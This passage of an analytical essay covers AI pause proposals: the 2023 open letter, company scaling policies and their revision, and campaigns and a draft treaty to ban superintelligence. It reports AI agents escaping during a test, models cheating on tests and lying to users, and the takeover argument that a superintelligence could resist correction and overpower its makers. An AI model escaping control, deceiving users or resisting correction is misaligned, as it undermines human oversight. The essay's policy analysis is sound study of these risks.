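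Some of the early signatures were false. Somebody shared the letter on social media before its release, and pranksters added names including those of LeCun and China's president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute then began to verify signatures.

The real signatures are good evidence that many informed people were worried, but poor evidence that they thought a six-month pause was the right remedy. The institute's staff wrote the letter with a few advisers, and everyone else saw it only when asked to sign. *Why They're Worried* (2023), a study based on interviews with signatories, found nobody who was strongly confident that a pause was realistic, and few who said they had signed because they agreed with most of the text. One signatory did not believe that anybody who signed "would actually expect a six-month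 pause".

### Hype and present harms

One of the angriest replies came from researchers whose work the letter cites in its first footnote, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper about the harms of ever larger language models. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) agreed with some of the institute's recommendations, such as labelling synthetic media, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wrote that companies were already exploiting workers, taking other people's data and concentrating power in a few hands, and that the letter addressed none of this. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and making them responsible for what their products produce. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, suspected that the letter would benefit the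 companies it was meant to help regulate.

The critics' objection to the letter's emphasis was reasonable. The letter includes questions about propaganda, lost jobs and the power of "unelected tech leaders", but does not mention the people traumatised by filtering AI output or the artists whose work companies had used. The institute later addressed this in part by acknowledging discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power in its FAQ, and by opening its policy paper with misinformation and bias. The paper's proposals for audits and liability would apply to those harms as well as to catastrophes. The two sides wanted many of the same laws but disagreed about which danger justified them.

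To test whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's present harms, two researchers, Hoes and Gilardi, exposed participants to accounts of AI as a threat to human survival. The participants became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026). The experiment cannot rule out that such accounts shift the attention of legislators and funders, who have limited time and money.

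The charge that the letter fed hype is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation for the boom: ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people worry. The timing supports this, since ChatGPT had been spreading for four months before the letter came out.

### Regulate products, not research

LeCun, by then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Ng that the call to delay research smacked of "a new wave of obscurantism". He wanted governments to regulate AI products as they regulate drugs, cars and aircraft, but to leave research and development alone. He thought it was too early to discuss how to make human-level AI safe, and compared doing so to designing seat belts for a car that does not exist.

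Later in the same conversation, LeCun said that OpenAI was no longer doing research but developing products, and that whether to stop product development "is a question". The letter mainly targeted that kind of work, so his distinction weakens it less than he suggested. Regulating only finished products also comes too late for some dangers, as when OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

LeCun and Ng both thought human-level AI was decades away. LeCun observed that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no car could yet drive itself everywhere, and that a language model trains on more text than a person could read in 22,000 years. He was right that the models learn inefficiently, but they became capable anyway. Ng could not see how a six-month pause would matter if human-level AI was 50 years away. The pause would matter more if that point was closer than he thought.

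Ng made a stronger argument when he said that asking competing laboratories to slow down was not "implementable". He also opposed a pause imposed by law, because governments would be stopping a technology they did not understand. This objection is less convincing, since the proposal was meant to give governments time to understand it. Ng instead proposed more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding, most of which the institute's policy paper also recommended a few days later.

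Ng also argued that a model better than GPT-4 would help people in education and healthcare, so a pause would do harm. The institute's FAQ does not weigh that harm. Other critics warned of a compute overhang, in which chips pile up during a pause and allow a sudden jump in AI capabilities afterwards. Bill Gates and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt also opposed the pause, according to ETCentric's *Mixed Reactions to 'Pause' on AI Models Larger than GPT-4* (2023).

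### Altman's missing details

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied to the letter on 13 April 2023, speaking by video link to an event at MIT. Business Insider reported that he agreed with "parts of the thrust" of it but said it was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". An earlier version of the letter had claimed that OpenAI was training GPT-5. "We are not and won't for some time," Altman said. He added that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4 between training and release, and that the letter ignored safety problems with what the company was building on top of that model.

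Altman was right that the letter lacked a usable threshold, but his company knew how much compute it had used to train GPT-4 and could have proposed one. The six months of testing also differed from the delay the institute wanted, because they came after the model had been trained.

In May Altman told the US Senate that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 within the next six months, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023). If so, a pause would have done little to delay OpenAI's next flagship model. But OpenAI could change its plans at any time, and outsiders could not check them. Google, meanwhile, was building Gemini, a rival to GPT-4. The institute had asked for a public and verifiable pause by every laboratory because one company's private schedule does not restrain the others.

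### Musk's rival company

On 14 April reporters found a Nevada business filing that named Musk as director of a new company, X.AI Corporation. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reports that the filing gave the founding date as 9 March, which was almost two weeks before the date on the letter. The essay *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI* argued more generally that the pause targeted OpenAI and would give other companies time to catch up.

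The matter came up in court three years later, during Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit business, which he lost in May 2026. OpenAI's lawyer asked him why he had not disclosed his plans for xAI when he signed the letter, and Musk answered that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026). The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, found it "ironic" that a man who warned of AI's risks was building a company "in the exact same space" (Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues, 2026).

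Musk had a conflict of interest and should have disclosed it. A halt above the level of GPT-4 would have held back OpenAI, while his company xAI, which had no model yet, could have kept working up to that level. His foundation had also given the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, about $4.2 million in 2021 and was its largest listed donor. Still, there is no sign that he wrote the letter, and Bengio and Russell had their own reasons for supporting it. The pause would have been unfair to OpenAI even without Musk's involvement, because any limit set at the level of the most advanced model restricts that model's developer first.

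### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Hinton, who had by then left Google. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, noted that Musk and Wozniak had not signed, nor had anyone at Meta.

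Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said a longer statement might have buried the message and drawn objections to small details. Meyer offered a less flattering explanation, that company leaders supported the sentence because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do with it. Both explanations are plausible, and both could be true, because the sentence contained no policy that sincere signatories might dispute or insincere ones would have to carry out.

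LeCun had told Ng in April that few people really believed AI might eliminate humanity. The statement settled that argument, because by the end of May the heads of leading laboratories had signed their names to that possibility. Their refusal to pause therefore did not mean that they dismissed the danger. On the day the statement came out, the Future of Life Institute complained in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that there was "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown", and that competition had intensified.

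### What the letter changed

No laboratory paused because of the letter, and no government imposed the moratorium it called for as a fallback. When the six months were up, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who leads the institute, said he had never expected an immediate pause. In *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact* (Albergotti, 2023), he said he had wanted to "make people feel safe having the conversation" about slowing down, because many were afraid of looking like Luddites. He credited the letter with prompting that conversation and mentioned the Senate hearings that followed.

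Evidence from the time supports Tegmark's account, although it was a convenient one to give after the pause failed to happen. The signatories interviewed for *Why They're Worried* did not expect a pause either, Bengio had spoken of needing to "raise the flag", and the institute wrote its April recommendations to be useful whether or not the laboratories listened.

His claim about the letter's effects is harder to check. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) lists Senate hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European AI law. These all came after the letter, but also after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which would have got politicians' attention anyway. The institute has a better case with UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency. By the institute's account, UNESCO used the letter to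 urge governments to put its ethical principles for AI into practice faster, though those principles did not include a pause.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist and AI researcher who had signed the letter, said in September that there had been "lots of photo opportunities, but not enough action". No new laws had passed, and no major company had committed to being open about its training data.

Marcus was right about laws and companies, but the letter probably hastened public debate about a pause. ChatGPT had already made some such debate likely. The institute had asked for research in its 2015 letter and for cooperation in its 2017 principles. After March 2023, politicians and journalists discussed stopping the largest training runs as a policy that serious people supported. The letter had far less influence on what companies built, and the compute thresholds that Europe and the United States later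 adopted did not limit the size of training runs.

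## Did company promises to stop at danger points replace a pause?

By September 2023, when the six months ran out, some people who worried about AI but saw no hope of an immediate pause were asking developers to test their models as they built them and stop if a test found a dangerous ability. People could agree to this whether they expected the danger within a year or decades later. *Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that laboratories should pause development if they detected "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", though nobody had settled what "sufficiently" meant.

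### How a coordinated pause would work

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, published the most detailed version of the idea at the end of that month. Their scheme begins with tests of every frontier model for abilities such as manipulating people, finding flaws in software or developing biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back its release and does the same with similar models. The developer also restricts access to any of these models that customers already use, and stops publishing related research so that others cannot quickly build the same thing. Companies taking part would also have to give up releasing frontier models openly so that they could restrict access later.

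The developer then notifies its competitors directly, through a public announcement or through a third party, and they stop work on similar models. Meanwhile, it isolates the failed model, guards it against theft and investigates why it failed. It tries to make the model safer through further training and adds controls such as a staged release. Work resumes only when the models meet a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest setting higher than the one that triggered the pause.

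This set conditions for starting and ending the pause, both of which the March letter had lacked. But Alaga and Schuett did not propose a danger threshold or say how alike two models must be to count as similar. They also knew of no established evaluations for whether a model could develop weapons, although OpenAI's outside testers had probed GPT-4 for this ability.

They described four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has the power to enforce it:

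| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outsiders or both | Nobody, though the public and whistleblowers can apply pressure | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor | The auditor |
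| Pausing requirements | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett regarded voluntary pausing as a stopgap. Money or national interest could outweigh public pressure to pause, and developers who test their own models may, deliberately or not, test them in ways that keep the results below the danger threshold. A contract would bind developers more tightly, but a rich company could pay the penalty and carry on. Alaga and Schuett thought a mutual auditor offered the best balance between what would help and what companies might accept, because every developer would face the same tests. Companies might still refuse to trust one auditor with decisions worth billions of dollars, and such an arrangement between competitors might break antitrust law. Only a legal requirement would cover a developer that did not want to take part.

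### What the companies promised

The companies adopted the parts of this idea that they could carry out alone. Anthropic (2023) published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023, eleven days before Alaga and Schuett's paper appeared. Anthropic credited the approach to ARC Evals, a nonprofit that tests AI models and is now called METR.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. It placed its own models at level 2. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of someone misusing it to cause a catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths, or would show early signs of being able to copy itself and operate without human help. Each level required its own security measures before training and its own safeguards before release. If its models advanced faster than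 these protections, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company's submission to the British government, called this perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy.

Anthropic planned to test a model at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more calculations. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. If a model triggered the warning and the next level's protections were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. Unless the test had been too cautious, training would resume only once the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the danger point, Anthropic would lock down its weights and consider deleting them. The company also promised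 to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

But Anthropic's board could amend the policy, and the company could loosen it in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. It might now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

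Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026. Under its December 2023 framework, OpenAI graded risks from low to critical. It would not release a model that still rated "high" after safeguards, but would stop development only at "critical". Google DeepMind's framework followed in May 2024. If a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready, the company would put work on hold or take other steps, such as running more precise tests.

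That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies including Meta, xAI and China's Zhipu AI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish frameworks defining the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below that level. The promise covered many more developers than Anthropic's policy, and its wording was just as strict. But each company set its own threshold and judged whether its own models had crossed it, and there was no penalty for breaking the promise. The companies also did not agree to stop when a rival's model failed a test, which Alaga and Schuett's coordinated scheme would have required.

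### Anthropic drops its promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) contained a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could do catastrophic damage unless measures were in place to keep the risks acceptable. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced it with a new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which turned the stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry. The company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

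Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If it has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, but only for as long as it believes the lead lasts. If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In April the company added that it might pause in other cases too, though that decision is entirely its own. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in those cases.

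Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

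The policy also relied on tests that proved less decisive than expected. Anthropic (2026) said its models now did well on most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low. But it could not show that the risk was high either, and more powerful models were available by the time a longer laboratory study was finished. Safeguards for the higher levels also looked unachievable. The company cited the research organisation RAND's view that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

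Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and meeting the requirements might then mean pausing for years. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the dangerous abilities or that the protections were on track. He did not think his colleagues had made unreasonable judgments, but he worried that later ones might not be honest. Alaga and Schuett had warned of much the same problem in 2023, when they proposed that an outside auditor run the tests. Anthropic instead relaxed the consequences of failing the tests, and it still mostly assesses its own models.

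### Was it ever a safeguard?

Critics objected that a promise is of little use if the company can withdraw it when it becomes hard to keep. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained in 2023 that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* collects these exchanges and concludes that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* said some people had chosen jobs partly because of those promises.

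Hubinger replied that he had called the lines clear but had not said they would never change. Karnofsky pointed to the exceptions and said he had never expected such policies to bring about a voluntary pause. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding commitment. Most of the critics Zvi quotes did not want the company to stop merely because it had once said it would. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he thought the company should still answer for having made the promise.

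The exceptions make the change smaller than many headlines suggested, but it was still substantial. As Williams and Freund point out, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival behaved recklessly. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them only if its rivals do so or it has a clear lead. Anthropic acknowledged in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen". It gave up the promise before any rival had triggered the exception, because it expected competition to make the promise harmful. The critics are right that the promise was worth very little as a guarantee that Anthropic would stop.

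The best defence of the change is that a company that stops alone only changes who leads. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay on self-improving AI that a pause by one company would put a new company in the lead but would not produce the wider deliberation that is missing, and Felstead agrees that it would accomplish little. Karnofsky believes that some companies close behind would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. This argument is strong against an open-ended stop by a company with close and less careful rivals, but weaker against a short delay by a company well ahead, which is why Anthropic retained its promise for that case.

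A pause might also persuade other people to act. Williams and Freund think it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and that admitting to unacceptable risk in a report would not have the same effect if the company released the model anyway. Karnofsky replies that without convincing evidence of danger, people would see a pause as a false alarm. He has some evidence for this. Anthropic turned on its level 3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

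### What the promises achieved

The promises changed what companies did when keeping them was difficult but manageable. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first Anthropic model to trigger the level 3 protections, after testers found that it might help novices build biological weapons, according to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. Anthropic released it with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick into giving such help without something like the policy, because the work required cooperation from many departments with other priorities. He is defending his own project, but his explanation is plausible. However, eight days before the release, Anthropic had weakened its security standard by exempting itself from having to protect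 the model against theft by sophisticated insiders.

The frameworks also made some testing public. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. The company had judged that the model could not yet replace an entry-level researcher, but found it increasingly hard to rule out that possibility with confidence. It now plans to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

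Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks and begun to require developers to publish their own. Karnofsky had hoped for this, but he concedes that no government has come close to requiring a pause under set conditions.

Anthropic's promise lasted nearly two and a half years and, as far as is publicly known, never stopped a training run. Companies have held back finished models, though. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model with public weights to run more safety tests, then released it in August. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos from general release because of its hacking ability, and gave access to selected organisations that could use it to fix software flaws. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this, because the version then in force set no danger threshold for cyberattacks.

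## Why did some campaigners move from a pause to a ban on superintelligence?

The six-month pause and the companies' conditional commitments were both based on the assumption that, with enough time or good enough tests, developers could make the next model safe and carry on. Some campaigners thought this was wrong for superintelligence. They believed that nobody knew how to make such a system safe or would find out within months, and that a test might reveal the danger only when it was too late to act. They concluded that nobody should build one yet.

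### "Shut it all down"

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter in TIME on 29 March 2023. He had co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, and had worked on AI safety for about twenty years. He respected the people who had signed the letter and thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none. But he was worried about AI smarter than people, while the letter focused on AI that could compete with them. He warned that a laboratory might build smarter-than-human AI without noticing.

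It took more than 60 years to get from the first proposals for AI to the systems of 2023. Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe, meaning only that it would not kill everyone, could well take at least half that long. Engineers in other fields can learn from their failures, but he argued that nobody would survive the first serious failure with superhuman AI.

He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would agree to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war.

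Some readers took Yudkowsky's article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All*, as a call for nuclear strikes. Two days later he explained that he meant striking a data centre even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation, and that he still opposed using nuclear weapons first. He wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that people who propose a treaty should be honest about this. He accepted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them, but cited Israel's 1981 attack on an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. In an online discussion of the article, one reader added Israel's 2007 strike on Syria. Another pointed out that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so neither is much of a guide to a confrontation with China.

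A third reader thought the plan made sense for someone who, like Yudkowsky, put the chance of catastrophe above 99%, but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put it below 20%. This objection is fair when applied to the airstrikes but weaker against the ban itself, which most countries might join without the use of force.

### The case for building nothing yet

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title refers to superintelligence built with anything like today's methods and understanding of AI.

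These campaigners argue that because developers train a model instead of programming it, no engineer writes its goals or can edit them. They add that training on long, difficult tasks makes the model better at pursuing goals, whatever those turn out to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the treaty proposal by MIRI's Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, restates the argument. It cites evidence that some current models cheat on tests and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts, and that people can still bypass their safeguards by prompting them.

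A superintelligent system with the wrong goals might get rid of people without hating them, because they could build a rival to it, or they might die as a side effect of something else it was doing. Its makers could not count on being able to correct it, because it would be better than they are at foreseeing such attempts. Yudkowsky compared their position to that of a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. Practice on weaker systems helps only partly, since the hardest problems may appear only in a system already strong enough to resist correction.

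The first part of this argument is strong, since developers do not dispute that they understand little of what happens inside their models. The claim that there is no second try is more open to question. If AI improves gradually, developers may live through many smaller failures and learn from them. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fits both views, because a leading company had failed to steer its own system, but everyone survived and could study what had gone wrong. AI companies also hope that AI systems will do much of the alignment research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to do this, while stronger ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. They concede that the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are today, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

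People can support a ban without sharing Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction. Scher and colleagues base their case on a 10% chance of extinction, a risk they say no government would accept from any other technology. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more, assuming somebody builds AI that outperforms people at every task. This is a better argument for a ban than the claim in the book's title, because it holds even if Yudkowsky and Soares are probably wrong.

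### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in".

The 2023 letter would have paused work on the next model at every leading laboratory for six months, after which work could resume regardless of what had been learned. The 2025 statement would let that work continue and prohibit only a kind of system that does not exist yet, until scientists and the public are persuaded to accept it. This makes the statement easier to sign, but a company could keep releasing stronger models every few months without violating it, because nobody has specified at which model the prohibition begins.

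The signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*. They also include former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and retired admiral Mike Mullen, who headed the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They did not need to agree on why superintelligence is dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, cites extinction, lost jobs, and risks to civil liberties, human dignity and national security. By late July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by the campaign group Ekō. That is more than twice as many as the 2023 letter had gathered after six months.

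Dean Ball, of the Foundation for American Innovation, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Marketing AI Institute reports that he concluded the ban would require an official institution to build superintelligence, under governments that already control armies and police. He called this "the worst possible way to build superintelligence".

### A treaty with numbers in it

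Scher and colleagues published the most detailed legal design in November 2025. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had appeared on the book's website. Under the new draft, each country would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone on its territory from doing so. The limits that follow apply to much smaller systems:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
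| Training with 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, and only methods on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for work such as safety testing, self-driving cars and medicine |
| Further training of older models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
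| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares such a cluster to what a well-funded university laboratory might own. The cluster would take about two years to reach the 10<sup>24</sup> limit.

The treaty would prohibit training runs even a tenth the size of the one that produced GPT-4, the first model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The 2023 letter would have let companies train models as powerful as GPT-4. The ban is aimed at a more distant danger but would restrict training much more tightly, though people could keep using existing models. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence requires. It compares the world to a driver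 in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead and ought to brake.

The draft treaty would also ban research on substantially better ways of training general-purpose AI, on spreading a training run over many small sites, and on faster AI chips, unless the treaty's technical body allowed it under supervision. In the strictest category, the restrictions would also cover teaching and publishing. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, would remain unrestricted. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their main precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made some nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, and they note that American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech.

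The agreement would have no end date, and its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over several years, experts agree on which methods work, and there are strong controls on misuse. A single, internationally monitored project would then proceed cautiously. They think this could take decades.

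These conditions partly answer Ball's objection, because researchers could gather some evidence from weaker systems before anyone built superintelligence. But the monitored project at the end looks much like the official institution he feared. Other critics said the treaty had no real exit plan. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *New report* replied that the treaty's governing body could change the rules over time. The AI Futures Project thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence altogether and proposes delaying it until 2040 rather than until conditions are met, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

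### The campaign in 2026

The Pro-Human AI Declaration, a Future of Life Institute project from 2026, made control over AI part of a broader programme. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #70* summarises the declaration's five principles. People should stay in charge of AI, be able to shut it down and avoid certain dangerous technologies. No company should have a monopoly, and the benefits should be widely shared. Children and families should be protected from manipulative products, AI should help people rather than replace them, and developers should answer for the harm they cause. More than 40 organisations signed, including faith groups and industry groups. The programme's breadth attracts allies, but many of them may care more about chatbots and children than about superintelligence, so their signatures are weak evidence of support for a ban.

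Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, calls directly for a ban. In June, Miotti (2026) argued in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that the international security system assumes people control the most dangerous weapons, whereas a superintelligent system would pursue its own aims and could overpower the state that built it. He concluded that no government would gain from having one. In September, Miotti (2026) urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". He wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home, then form a group of countries that would use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tried to build it. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, recommends that Britain likewise begin with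 a ban at home.

Miotti's argument is the best answer to the fear that rivals will race ahead, because a country has no reason to race to build something that would destroy it. But it works only on governments that believe nobody can control superintelligence, since a government that expects to control it still has reason to want it first.

He also points out that nuclear non-proliferation once looked hopeless, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The comparison is more encouraging about diplomacy than about results. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the treaty, and by the campaigners' own reasoning a ban on superintelligence must not fail even once. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, the MIRI draft's lead author acknowledged two more differences. Governments own the world's nuclear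 weapons, while private companies build AI, and the improvements that make AI more useful also make it more dangerous.

Some demands now go further than the 2025 statement. In September 2026 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for an immediate pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His proposed ban could not be lifted under any condition, including proof of safety.

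### Can a law define superintelligence?

The Future of Life Institute describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Sanders adds that it can operate "independently beyond our control". A company with a superhuman but controllable system would break a law based on the institute's definition, but could argue that one based on Sanders's did not apply. Scher and colleagues define superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test whether a system had that ability.

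The draft makes the definition matter less by treating anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission as trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would have to prove only how large the training run was, much as the police can enforce a speed limit without proving that a driver was about to crash. This approach is legally sound, but it makes the ban less appealing. People who signed the 2025 statement could reasonably think they were opposing one extreme technology, whereas a workable law would also stop ordinary progress in general-purpose AI.

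Another way round the problem is to prohibit a particular activity. When world leaders met at the UN in September 2026, Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called for a halt to "the most dangerous capabilities, in particular recursive self-improvement" (*Statement*, 2026). Inspectors could at least look for recursive self-improvement in existing companies. But AI systems already write most of the code at Anthropic, so lawmakers would still have to decide how much automation to allow.

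### Better algorithms against a fixed limit

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. MIRI uses an estimate that the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year, and thinks the recent trend is much faster. Even at the slower rate, in just over four years a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP could produce a model that would take 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, which alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of about seven.

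A fixed limit would therefore fail, so the treaty starts with a low limit to leave a margin, allows the technical body to lower it at once in an emergency, and bans research that would make it obsolete. The compute limit works only if the research ban holds, and the ban is the weaker of the two because a new idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. A reader of the MIRI explanation on LessWrong suggested that 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, or 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough for superintelligence. The reader wrote that nobody could realistically police that, so a plan should not depend on it. MIRI itself calls its thresholds a gamble.

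Scher and colleagues reply that delay makes the gamble worse. While frontier AI still needs thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can concentrate on data centres. If research continues, consumer computers may eventually be enough to develop it. The researchers think monitoring those computers would be wrong even if it were possible.

One of Scher and colleagues' assumptions has weakened. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. Claude now does most of Anthropic's coding, which is easier than inventing a new training method, but the draft would leave models like it in use. If such models can do a substantial part of AI research, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as what they train, which Scher and colleagues say would be more invasive.

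### Who would hold the power?

Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, and the two could amend the treaty without any other member's consent. A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb a project to build superintelligence in another country. The council would review the attack afterwards, but because it needs consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

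In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one more prohibition would be "a drop in the bucket", since governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. They add that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism, and that the ban would stop governments as well as companies from building superintelligence.

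Scher and colleagues concede that someone could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but think the alternative is worse, because if a company managed to build a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared international control as safeguards, and expect that other powerful states may join the council.

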